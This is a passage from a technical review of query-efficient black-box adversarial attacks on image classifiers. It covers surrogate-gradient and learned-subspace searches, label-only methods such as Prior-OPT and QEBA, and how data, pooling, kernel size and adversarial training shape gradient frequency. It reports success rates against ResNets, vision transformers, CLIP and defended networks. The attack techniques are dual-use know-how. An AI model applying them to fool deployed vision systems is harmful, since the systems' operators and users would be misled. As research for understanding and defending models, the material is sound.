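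Fewer dimensions can't fully explain why the grouped search works, because it also helped greatly after a Gaussian start, where runs of equal signs average only about two values and would leave about 75,000 groups. The order of the flips may be another reason. The search sorts the groups by sign, so one of its first flips would turn all the lowered values into raised ones. That produces almost the same uniform change as the better of the two simple starts, and the success rates after a Gaussian start are close to those for the uniform change.

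The full attack is most useful when few queries are allowed. Within 50 queries, and with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05, it fooled a ResNet-50 on 55% of images, compared with 22.5% for ADBA, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. By 3,000 queries, the rates were 100% and 99%. On a large CLIP model, the rates within 50 queries were 39.5% and 7.5%.

Knowing which frequency the network is most sensitive to would help further, but that frequency can work poorly on other networks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues raised the success rate on ResNet-50 by 8.5 percentage points at 50 queries and 5 points at 500 by building the start from that network's most sensitive frequency. Using a frequency chosen for a different network lowered success on the vision transformer by as much as 21 points. An attacker who doesn't know which network they face is therefore safer using the image's general frequency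 profile.

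## Attacks that learn a subspace from another model

An attacker with a surrogate model can compute any number of gradients without querying the target. The simplest method is to compute the surrogate's gradient at the image under attack and try that direction on the target. This works if the two models have similar gradients at the same image, even if gradients at different images have nothing in common. The attacker can also build a search subspace from the surrogate's gradients at many images. This subspace is better than a smooth one only if particular gradient directions recur across images, as the third view holds.

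Tramèr and colleagues counted 24.87 transferable directions per MNIST image. They computed the directions separately for each image, so the count is evidence only that models share such directions at the same image.

### A random basis costs little until queries approach k

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) first tested a restricted search without a surrogate model. The test ran the bandit attack by Ilyas and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a WideResNet as the target and a limit of 2,000 queries. For each image, it drew k random perpendicular directions and took every probe from their span. Raising k above 500, out of 3,072 dimensions, barely changed the failure rate or the number of queries. At k = 2,000, about 10% of attacks failed, about the same as without the restriction.

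They took this as evidence that the problem has fewer dimensions than the image. However, the result would look the same if the gradients had no structure at all. Each probe takes two queries and reveals the slope along one direction. If the gradient stayed the same during an attack, B probes would combine into an estimate with a cosine similarity to the gradient of about

1/√(d/k + d/B).

The cosine depends mostly on the smaller of k and B. In a separate comparison, the unrestricted bandit attack took a median of 266 queries on this network, so B = 133. The formula then gives a cosine of 0.20 for the whole space, 0.18 for k = 500 and 0.11 for k = 50. A random restriction therefore does little harm while k is well above the number of probes, but it never improves the estimate.

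An attack that used all 2,000 queries would lose more, with a cosine of 0.33 instead of 0.50 for k = 500. The measured loss was smaller, probably because the gradient changes during a long attack and the early probes go out of date.

### The surrogate's gradient at the current image

In their main attack, Yan and colleagues replaced the bandit attack's random directions with surrogate gradients and kept the rest the same. At each step, the attacker picks a surrogate at random and computes the gradient of its loss at the current altered image. The directions change whenever the image changes, so the attacker does not search a fixed subspace. To get more directions from a few surrogates, Yan and colleagues randomly switched off parts of each one, which changes its gradient somewhat. The share switched off rose from 5% to 50% during the attack.

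The surrogates were weaker than the targets and had different training data. For CIFAR-10, they were an AlexNet and four VGG networks trained on only 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they were three ResNets trained on 75,000 images. The table shows results for 1,000 images per target, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Target | Median queries, NES | Bandit attack | Surrogate gradients | Failure rate, bandit attack | Surrogate gradients |
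|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet (CIFAR-10) | 1,300 | 266 | 60 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 800 | 222 | 96 | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| PNAS-Net (ImageNet) | 1,300 | 552 | 160 | 12.1% | 4.2% |
| SENet (ImageNet) | 900 | 300 | 66 | 6.4% | 1.9% |

On ImageNet, the bandit attack already searched a smooth subspace of 50 by 50 tiles. Surrogate gradients reduced its median number of queries by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5, so smoothness alone can't explain their advantage. A typical attack on SENet tried at most 33 directions, whereas 33 random directions would hold about 0.02% of the gradient's energy.

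Switching off parts of the surrogates mainly made the attack fail less often. On CIFAR-10, the attack with five surrogates failed on 0.3% of images, compared with 9.6% when no parts were switched off. Yan and colleagues report that adding random directions instead did not help much. The attack failed on only 0.6% of images using a single VGG-19 with parts switched off, so the attacker doesn't need a large collection of models.

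The advantage was smaller when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. On the WideResNet, the median fell from 1,510 queries to 690, but the average fell only from 5,003 to 4,360. Ordinary surrogates also reduced the median against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, from 270 queries to 96.

### Weighting a guess when only labels are visible

A surrogate gradient can be useful even if it is a poor estimate of the target model's gradient. By the formula for label-only probes, an attacker needs about πdα²/2 random probes to reach a cosine similarity of α with the target's gradient. For an ImageNet input and α = 0.1, that is about 2,400 queries. A surrogate gradient with the same cosine similarity requires no queries to the target, but the attacker doesn't know in advance how accurate it is.

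Ma and colleagues studied how to combine such a guess with random probes. Their attacks use ray search, which looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. Measuring the distance to the boundary in one direction takes a binary search with several queries. An earlier attack, Sign-OPT, avoids most of these searches by turning the direction slightly towards a random vector and checking, with one query, whether the boundary gets closer.

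The attacker gets a guess from a surrogate by finding the surrogate's boundary along the current direction and computing the gradient of its score gap there. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the distance along the ray, which the attacker can't compute directly because binary search isn't differentiable.

The simplest way to use the guess is to treat it like another random vector and keep only the sign of its effect. This wastes a good guess, because it gets no more weight than a random vector. With 200 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, a perfect guess and 199 random vectors would give an estimate whose expected cosine with the gradient is only 0.07, compared with 0.20 for random vectors alone. In this example, the guess helps only if its own cosine with the gradient is between about 0.014 and 0.61.

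Prior-OPT, the stronger method, combines the random vectors into one direction. It uses binary search to measure the slope along that direction and along the guess, then weights each direction by its slope. For an ImageNet input with 99 random vectors and a guess with a cosine of 0.1, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.10, compared with 0.02 for random vectors alone.

Ma and colleagues show that Prior-OPT gives a better estimate than Sign-OPT if the squared cosine of a single guess exceeds about 2/(πd). This condition is very weak, since even a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d. Meeting it doesn't guarantee a more efficient attack, because the comparison leaves out the queries that the binary searches use.

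The table shows the Euclidean length of the perturbation after 10,000 queries, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, when any wrong label counted as success. ResNet-50 was the only surrogate in the third column. The second surrogate was a SENet for the ResNet-101 and a transformer for the other targets.

| Target | Sign-OPT, no surrogate | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | Two surrogates | Five surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
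| ResNet-101 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 9.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| GC ViT | 7.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| ViT | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 | – |

A ResNet-50 was a good surrogate for a larger ResNet but not for the transformers. On the ViT, it helped for the first 2,000 queries, but after that the attacker did worse than with no surrogate. Adding a transformer surrogate helped much more on all three transformer targets. Gradient directions at the same image therefore seem to match much more closely between similar architectures, and an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture should use several different surrogates.

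Prior-OPT performed poorly in long targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries on the ViT, the average perturbation length was 12.7 with two surrogates and 8.3 with none. One difficulty is that a direction leading to the desired class in the target model may not lead there in the surrogate, so the attacker has to choose a substitute class before computing the guess.

### Linear and nonlinear maps learned from many gradients

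The experiments so far compare models at the same image. QEBA's principal components are a more direct test of whether directions recur across images, because Li and colleagues built them from surrogate gradients at many images. The components worked about as well as smooth subspaces of the same size, which suggests that the recurring directions helped little beyond being smooth.

A linear subspace may also be too simple to describe those gradients. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* proposes learning a map that turns k random numbers into an image-sized probe. For this map, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (which also learns a distribution for its compressed codes), and a generative adversarial network, or GAN (which learns to produce patterns that a second network can't distinguish from real gradients).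 For ImageNet, they used 500,000 gradients from five surrogates. The autoencoders had k = 9,408, the same as QEBA.

Let g be the target's gradient, and let J be the matrix of the map's derivatives. The expected cosine for B label-only probes is then at most about

0.8√(B/k) × ‖Jᵀg‖/(l‖g‖),

where l is the smallest factor by which J stretches a vector. If the map is linear and its k directions are perpendicular with length 1, then l = 1 and ‖Jᵀg‖/‖g‖ is the captured length ρ, which gives the formula for QEBA. The bound doesn't depend on how curved the map is, so a nonlinear map can't raise this upper limit unless its derivatives are better aligned with the gradient.

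Curvature affects only the lower bound, through an error term ω that should be small. For a linear map,

ω = ½δβL²,

where δ is the probe length, β limits how quickly the score's gradient changes, and L is the largest factor by which J stretches a vector. If the boundary is flat, β is zero and a linear map has no error to remove. If it curves, the researchers prove that for any linear map there is a nonlinear one with the same derivatives at the boundary point and a smaller ω.

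However, the first construction in the proofs only shortens the probes. A probe that would have moved the image by δJu instead moves it by (1 − aδ/2)δJu, for some positive constant a. The direction is unchanged, so an attacker using the linear map could get the same benefit by choosing a smaller δ. The second construction pushes each probe along the target's true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know. The proofs therefore don't show that a map learned from surrogate gradients will produce better directions than a linear one.

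The attack also departs from the theory. The attacker feeds random vectors to the trained network and uses its outputs as probes. The researchers justify this by assuming that the network is nearly linear over the range of those inputs. If the network is strongly nonlinear, its outputs can together span many more than k dimensions, so the estimate is no longer confined to a k-dimensional subspace.

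In tests on 50 image pairs per dataset, both autoencoder versions needed smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump and often did better than QEBA. The GAN version was less reliable. It stopped improving early on ImageNet, but on a face classifier that judged only whether the mouth was slightly open, it reached a perturbation length of 3.9 within a few hundred queries. The other learned or smooth searches took more than 1,000 queries to do so, and HopSkipJump took more than 10,000.

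The face result is good evidence that gradients can be very similar from one image to another when the task is narrow. The face task has only two classes, and the relevant pixels are probably in a similar place in most of the photographs. The early stall on ImageNet suggests that a generator can't rely on such a simple pattern when there are 1,000 classes.

### An autoencoder trained on surrogate gradients

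Liu and colleagues' argument about the rank of the Jacobian applies to one image at a time, but they also built their attack from gradients at many images. They computed a DenseNet-121's gradients at 9,000 auxiliary images and weighted them towards the pixels that an explanation method such as Grad-CAM marked as important. They then trained an autoencoder to reconstruct both the original and the weighted gradients. During an attack, the decoder turns random codes into probes for an existing method such as HopSkipJump.

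The table shows median perturbation lengths for attacks with Grad-CAM weighting, where any wrong label counted as success. Liu and colleagues used 100 correctly classified images per target, plus 1,000 more ImageNet images for the vision transformer. Caltech-101 is a separate collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Target | Auxiliary images | HopSkipJump | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
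| Vision transformer, ImageNet | ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Caltech-101 | 1.63 | 1.35 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | ImageNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | Caltech-101 | 2.05 | 1.36 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | ImageNet | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-34, car models | ImageNet | 2.94 | 2.51 |

The largest improvement was on the bird classifier. HopSkipJump took about 10,000 queries to fool it on 34% of images with perturbations of length 2 or less, while the restricted attack took fewer than 1,000. Liu and colleagues aimed to run every attack until it had nearly converged, but HopSkipJump must still have been far from the shortest perturbation, because an unrestricted search can reach any perturbation that a restricted one can.

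These gains may come more from smoothness than from recurring directions. Liu and colleagues did not compare their label-only attacks with attacks using a low-frequency subspace or resized patterns of the same size. On the two ImageNet targets, the autoencoder reduced the median length by a factor of about 1.5 at most. Restricting qFool to low frequencies reduced it by factors of 1.4 on VGG-19 and 1.6 on ResNet-50 without a surrogate. The comparison is rough because the attacks and networks differ, but it suggests that the learned directions add little beyond smoothness. The bird result is harder to explain by smoothness.

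The results with different auxiliary images also suggest that the useful directions are fairly general. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, HopSkipJump alone reached a median perturbation length of 1.81. Adding the autoencoder reduced the median to 0.58 with auxiliary images from ImageNet, 0.64 with Caltech-101, 0.75 with faces and 0.79 with cars. Gradients computed on faces probably contain few directions specific to birds, yet they gave most of the improvement. The decoder may also contribute, because it builds each probe by enlarging a coarse grid through layers of convolutions, which could favour smooth patterns whatever the training data.

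Liu and colleagues tested principal components, which worked about as well as searching without restriction. They conclude that the gradients need a nonlinear description. A simpler explanation is that they kept 9,024 components from 9,000 images. If each image contributed one gradient, the components would include every direction in the data, and the method could not separate directions that recur across images from those specific to one image. Li and colleagues had used far more gradients than components, and their subspace reduced the number of queries.

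The best evidence for a gain beyond smoothness comes from the score-based test. Liu and colleagues used the version of the bandit attack that already assumes neighbouring derivatives are similar. On ImageNet, their autoencoder lowered the attack's median length from 10.55 to 4.00. But they kept the attack's default settings, and the earlier failures on VGG16 show that settings chosen for one network can work badly on another.

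They also attacked four networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The table shows the accuracy that remained under attack with Grad-CAM weighting.

| Defence | Budget | HopSkipJump | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, bird species | Length 2 | 74% | 24% |
| Defensive distillation, bird species | Length 2 | 57% | 28% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 58% | 47% |
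| Adversarially trained WideResNet, ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 76% | 59% |

The ImageNet results are more informative about robust networks, because adversarial training seems to have added almost no robustness to the bird classifier. Liu and colleagues trained it with one such method, TRADES, using a budget of 5, but their attack still needed a median length of only 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary classifier. On the two ImageNet networks, the autoencoder lowered accuracy by 11 and 17 percentage points. With about 100 images per network, each accuracy has a standard error of around 5 points.

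### Searching compressed images instead of gradients

An attacker can also train an autoencoder on images and search its latent space, the space of its compressed codes. This requires no surrogate classifier, so success doesn't show whether models share gradients. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with restricting the search this way. The decoder may be unable to produce any adversarial image close enough to the original, because the restricted space lacks the directions that lead to one. The decoder also reconstructs images imperfectly, so the output is blurred or altered even before the attacker changes the code.

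They largely avoid the reconstruction error by adding only a difference to the original image. If x is the image, z its code and G the decoder, a new code z′ gives the altered image

x + G(z′) − G(z).

When z′ equals z, the two decoded images cancel and the original is unchanged. A gradient-trained decoder such as Liu and colleagues' doesn't have this problem, because the attacker adds its output directly to the image, but it can still miss useful directions.

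Khine and colleagues say that using differences also expands the search from k dimensions to as many as 2k. Their theorem covers differences between any two decoded images, but in an attack on a particular image, G(z) is fixed. Subtracting a fixed image from every output only shifts the set of outputs, so the attacker still has at most k dimensions to search and still can't reach the missing directions.

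They measured visual quality with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. After 1,000 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50, counting any wrong label as a success, their attack averaged 0.977, compared with 0.546 for HopSkipJump and 0.682 for CGBA, a more recent label-only attack. Using the same autoencoder, trained only on ImageNet, the attack scored 0.980 on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of places, where CGBA scored 0.785. The comparison doesn't include QEBA, and smooth changes probably score higher on structural similarity than pixel noise of the same length, so part of the advantage may again come from smoothness.

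## Does the concentration come from the data, the architecture or the training?

In most tests, subspaces learned from surrogate models have added little beyond smoothness, so an attacker who faces an unfamiliar network relies mainly on its gradients being smooth. How reliable that assumption is depends on what makes the gradients smooth. If the cause is the photographs, any network that classifies photographs well should have smooth gradients. If it is the architecture, a new design could remove the smoothness, and if it is the training method, a defender could change the gradients by retraining the same network.

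### What a linear classifier learns, and when

A linear classifier is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose it predicts the label as w·x, the images and labels have mean zero, and training starts from w = 0. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. Let λᵢ be the variance of the images along their i-th principal direction, and cᵢ the covariance of that component with the label. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the weight in that direction changes at the rate cᵢ − λᵢwᵢ, so at time t it is

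wᵢ(t) = (cᵢ/λᵢ)(1 − exp(−λᵢt)).

The input gradient of a linear classifier is w itself, so the formula gives the gradient's energy in every direction at every stage of training. Early in training, wᵢ is about cᵢt. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so only directions with high variance can have a large cᵢ. The early gradient therefore lies mostly in those directions, which in photographs are mostly low frequencies. At convergence, wᵢ is cᵢ/λᵢ, which can be large even in directions where the images hardly vary.

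For example, suppose the label has variance 1, a strong direction has λ = 1 and c = 0.5, and a faint one has λ = 0.01 and c = 0.02. At t = 1, their weights are 0.32 and 0.02, so the faint direction holds 0.4% of the gradient's energy. The weights are equal at about t = 29. At convergence they are 0.5 and 2, and the faint direction holds 94% of the energy, although it reduces the mean squared error by only 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the strong one. Most of a gradient can therefore lie in directions that contribute little to accuracy.

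If we swap the two directions in the example's data and change nothing else, the weights should swap too.

Suppose we change the architecture by adding a fixed layer that multiplies direction i by mᵢ before the trainable weight. The exponent becomes −mᵢ²λᵢt, so the classifier learns that direction faster or slower but ends with the same weight. Architecture can change the final gradient only if training stops early or if many different weights fit the training images equally well, and both are common with real networks.

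Training on noisy images changes the final weights. With random noise of variance μ in every direction, the final weight in direction i is cᵢ/(λᵢ + μ). At μ = 0.1, the faint direction's share of the energy falls from 94% to 14%. Adversarial training also penalizes large gradients, so it should similarly favour high-variance directions.

### Swapping the frequencies in the training images

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) directly tested the effect of the data. They measured the smallest adversarial perturbation within each of a series of small DCT subspaces, from low frequencies to high. For a LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the perturbation had to be much longer at high frequencies than at low ones. For a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, its length was nearly the same at all frequencies.

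They then reversed the order of the DCT coefficients in every image, which swaps low and high frequencies without losing information, and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern reversed too, and the short perturbations were now at high frequencies, which the architecture alone can't explain. On CIFAR-10, the pattern was weak to begin with, so reversing the coefficients changed little.

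The new curves did not exactly mirror the old ones, which leaves some role for the architecture. But an attacker who searched only low frequencies on the reversed ImageNet network would be searching the wrong ones.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested the effect of removing information from the training data. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest half of the frequencies on each axis, a quarter of the dimensions. The network became almost insensitive to high frequencies, yet its accuracy on the original images was 89.67%, only about 3 percentage points below that of a network trained on those images. The network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly, so it had come to depend heavily on high frequencies, even though training without them gave nearly the same accuracy.

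A network already trained on the original images also lost its high-frequency sensitivity after a few more epochs on the filtered ones. The linear example can't reproduce this, because filtered images have no variance or covariance with the label at high frequencies, so gradient flow would leave the weights there unchanged. A convolutional network uses the same kernels for all frequencies, which may be why training on some frequencies changes its response to others. The result is also evidence against leftover random weights being the main source of sensitivity in such networks, because the filtered images left three quarters of the dimensions unused.

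In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues compared how much networks depend on low frequencies in different datasets. During training, they randomly removed 90% of the lowest 16 of the 64 frequencies in an 8 by 8 DCT. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. TinyImageNet has smaller images than ImageNet, and they report similar behaviour across image sizes, so resolution alone probably doesn't explain the difference from CIFAR-10.

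However, the data don't fully determine which frequencies a network uses. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet models on images without their low frequencies. The models were more than 50% accurate, although the remaining detail was almost invisible to people. ImageNet's high frequencies therefore contain plenty of information about the labels, even though the standard ResNet-50 is most sensitive to low ones. This could be because networks learn high-variance directions first, and training may fit the labels before low-variance directions receive much weight.

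### Pooling gives a network preferences before it sees any data

*Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) used artificial datasets that differed only in the direction v that distinguished their two classes. All other directions contained much stronger random noise. A linear classifier can separate the classes equally well whatever v is. For each v, chosen from the Fourier basis, the researchers trained several convolutional networks on 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels.

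All the networks except LeNet fitted nearly all the training images in every case, but they classified new images well only for some frequencies. Even a DenseNet failed on many datasets that simple logistic regression could handle. Removing the pooling layers made performance much more even across frequencies.

Pooling has this effect because it averages neighbouring values and keeps only some of the averages. Averaging four consecutive values erases a pattern that alternates from one value to the next. Slower patterns survive, but keeping only every fourth average makes four different frequencies indistinguishable, so noise from three of them mixes with the signal in the other.

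The same study solves an idealized linear network with average pooling. At initialization, the average energy of the network's input gradient at each frequency is proportional to m², where m is the fraction of that frequency's amplitude that survives pooling. With 4 by 4 pixel windows, 61% of the energy falls in the lowest quarter of frequencies on each axis, which make up 6.25% of the dimensions. Li and colleagues found 25% of the energy in a subspace of that size in a real network. Average pooling could therefore more than account for the concentration they found, but strides and max-pooling layers make the gradient rougher again.

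For real networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues drew many sets of random weights, computed the input gradients and took the principal directions of those gradients, which they call the architecture's neural anisotropy directions. Test accuracy on the artificial datasets fell steadily from the leading directions to the last ones, so the directions predict what a network learns easily. For a ResNet-18, some of the directions consist of regularly spaced spikes across the frequency spectrum, so the order does not simply run from low frequencies to high.

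Two tests on CIFAR-10 show that the preferences matter for photographs too. When the researchers reversed the order of the images' components in the basis of these directions, networks still fitted the training set but did much worse on new images. The researchers also added a faint signal to every training image that identified its class. When the signal lay along the leading directions, a ResNet-18 relied on it and failed on ordinary test images. The network made almost no use of a signal along the last directions, and classified ordinary test images nearly as well as usual.

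An attacker who knows the architecture could compute these directions without any data or queries and use them as a search subspace. That would work only if the directions still matter after training. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) describes later work by Movahedi and colleagues, who propose that the directions persist. Neither study tests them in a query attack.

### Small kernels let high frequencies in

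*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) argues that small convolutional kernels push both gradients and adversarial perturbations towards high frequencies. This seems to contradict the smoothness view. The journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), extends the tests to five small datasets and to networks trained on ImageNet.

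They compared three kinds of layer: convolutions with kernels as wide as the image, convolutions with small kernels, and layers with small kernels but separate weights at every position. For each, they measured the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies. Convolutions with small kernels had the highest half-power frequencies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. MNIST and FashionMNIST were exceptions, which the researchers attribute to a lack of useful high-frequency detail. On grey versions of CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share of the weights fell as the kernels grew from 3 to 32 pixels wide, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

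In their clearest experiment, they hid a signal in every CIFAR-10 image that occupied one band of frequencies and identified the image's class. The table shows the test accuracy of linear networks when the signal was at high frequencies. Without the signal, the networks were about 40% to 43% accurate.

| Layers | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels as wide as the image | 41.4% | 41.0% |
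| Small kernels, separate weights at each position | 46.2% | 54.7% |
| Small kernels, shared weights | 53.6% | 98.5% |

All these networks end in a fully connected layer and have no nonlinear units, so they can represent essentially the same linear classifiers. The difference must come from which of these classifiers training produces. Weight sharing matters as much as the small kernels.

But the deep network with small shared kernels also detected the signal at medium frequencies, with 94.2% accuracy, and every network detected it at low frequencies. Small kernels therefore seem to let a network use more of the frequency spectrum, rather than biasing it toward high frequencies.

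The theoretical argument supports the same reading. Caro and colleagues rely on the uncertainty principle for Fourier transforms, by which a kernel that covers few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. Their stated theorem, that shrinking the kernels concentrates more energy in high frequencies, can't hold for every kernel. A kernel with the weights 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 responds mainly to the highest frequencies, and cutting it to 1, −1, 1 spreads its response towards lower ones. Shrinking a kernel moves energy to higher frequencies only if the wide kernel favoured low ones, as it probably would after training on photographs.

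The half-power frequencies also compare networks only with each other, not with white noise. There are far more high frequencies than low ones, so a disc that holds half of white noise's energy reaches about 80% of the way to the highest horizontal frequency. A convolutional network's half-power frequency could therefore be higher than another network's while its gradient is still much smoother than noise. The perturbations may also exaggerate the effect. Maiya and colleagues point out that keeping only the signs of the gradient, as maximum-norm attacks usually do, turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content.

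### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the effect of adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, perturbations of networks with standard training have at least as much energy at high frequencies as at low ones. Yin and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-28-10 and found the energy spread uniformly over all frequencies, which means a concentration ratio of 1. They call such perturbations high-frequency, but only relative to photographs, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. The nearly equal perturbation lengths that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found for the DenseNet-121 agree with a uniform spectrum. Maiya and colleagues measured the gradients of a ResNet-18 under attack and found them larger at high frequencies, where attacks on that network also worked better.

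Adversarial training moves CIFAR-10 perturbations to low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that the spectrum of the perturbations then resembled that of photographs, and Maiya and colleagues found that both the gradients and the most effective attacks shifted to lower frequencies.

On ImageNet, the perturbations of convolutional networks are mainly low- to mid-frequency even before adversarial training. Maiya and colleagues found this for gradients on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that TinyImageNet networks are much more vulnerable at low frequencies, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks are vulnerable at both low and high frequencies.

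Yin and colleagues added noise to ImageNet images along one Fourier direction at a time and found a standard ResNet-50 highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies in their map. The map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, about 8% of the total for a 224-pixel image. QEBA searches roughly the same band, which an attacker would call low-frequency, so the result is compatible with the success of low-frequency attacks.

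The direction of adversarial training's effect is clearer than the reason for it. Training with random noise had a similar effect in Yin and colleagues' tests, as the linear example predicts. Both methods made the CIFAR-10 network more robust at high frequencies and less robust at the very lowest. Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with speckle noise from 70% to 82%, but lowered accuracy on foggy images, where the change is mostly low-frequency, from 90% to 73%.

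Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that changing the output of an adversarially trained network took larger perturbations than changing that of a standard one, with the largest increase at high frequencies. Yet the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network had almost all their energy at low frequencies, so training against low-frequency changes had also made the network less sensitive to high-frequency ones.

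They reproduced such a jump in an artificial task with two informative directions. One had a weak signal but needed only a straight boundary, while the other had a strong signal but needed a complicated, alternating one. Networks used the complicated boundary when the weak signal's size was below 0.2 and switched abruptly to the straight one when it was above 0.5. Small shifts in the training images can therefore change which directions a network uses, and the smooth shrinkage in the linear example captures only part of what adversarial training does.

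Frequency doesn't explain every change in robustness either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

The shift to low frequencies helps to explain why the low-frequency attacks of Sharma, Ding and Brubaker worked well against defended ImageNet models. If the defences had already made the models much less sensitive to high frequencies, an attacker would lose little by leaving those frequencies out. An account of the work by the lab RBC Borealis describes restricting the perturbation to low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT components. A low-frequency mask of 128 by 128 components keeps about 18% of the components in a 299 by 299 pixel image.

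A defender can also train against low-frequency attacks. Maiya and colleagues restricted the perturbations in adversarial training to one frequency or band at a time, and each network became robust to attacks at the frequencies it was trained on. Networks trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks at a fairly wide range of other frequencies, more so than networks trained on low frequencies did. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) changes a network's sensitivity to different frequencies more directly, by adding a penalty based on the Fourier transform of the input gradient. The researchers found that the frequencies a network was sensitive to depended on the dataset, the architecture and the training method.

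### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have almost no convolutions, so they can be used to test the argument about small kernels. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. All the transformers had lower-frequency perturbations than the ResNet, and larger patches lowered the frequencies further.

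The first layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every patch, which makes it a convolution with a large stride. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations moved to even lower frequencies. This is good evidence that weight sharing contributes, although two of the three modified networks were about 4 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

The journal version reports the same order for networks trained on ImageNet. Purely convolutional networks had the highest half-power frequencies and vision transformers the lowest. Hybrids of the two were in between, as were networks built mainly from fully connected layers.

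In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the frequencies above a cut-off from adversarial images and measured how accurately networks classified the result. For four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40% as they raised the cut-off and then fell to zero, so middle and high frequencies caused most of the loss in accuracy. For three transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on adversarial images than on clean ones at low cut-offs. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with four attack methods.

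The comparison has two weaknesses. First, heavy blurring makes clean images hard to classify too. If a convolutional network already classifies blurred images poorly, the low-frequency part of an attack can't reduce its accuracy much further. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by exchanging frequencies between clean and adversarial images without blurring either, but they did this only for ResNet-18s. Second, a 32-pixel image would normally be enlarged before being given to a transformer with 16-pixel patches. If the images were enlarged here, all of their original detail would be at low frequencies, which could produce part of the difference.

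These findings fit poorly with the CLIP measurements by Nie and colleagues, which showed little concentration at low frequencies, but both can be correct. A transformer may have lower-frequency perturbations than a convolutional network even if its gradient is only slightly smoother than noise. CLIP encoders also learn to match images with captions instead of choosing among fixed classes, so the difference could come from the training task as well as the architecture.

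There is less evidence on how adversarial training changes a transformer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning one on low- and high-frequency corruptions changed its attention patterns but did not fundamentally change its sparse features. A transformer may therefore become more robust without learning a new set of features.

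### Vision-language models and a different kind of spectrum

Research on models that answer questions about images has focused more on hiding perturbations than on saving queries. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) notes that attackers can make a perturbation harder to see by keeping it at high frequencies. Query attacks usually restrict the perturbation to low frequencies instead, and high frequencies would be a poor choice for an attacker with few queries if the model's gradients are smooth.

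*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) looked for concentration inside the model. Its "spectral" subspaces are spanned by singular vectors of a layer's weight matrix and are unrelated to image frequencies. Each singular vector is a direction in the layer's input, and its singular value is how much the layer stretches or shrinks inputs along that direction. The layer shrinks inputs most along the bottom vectors.

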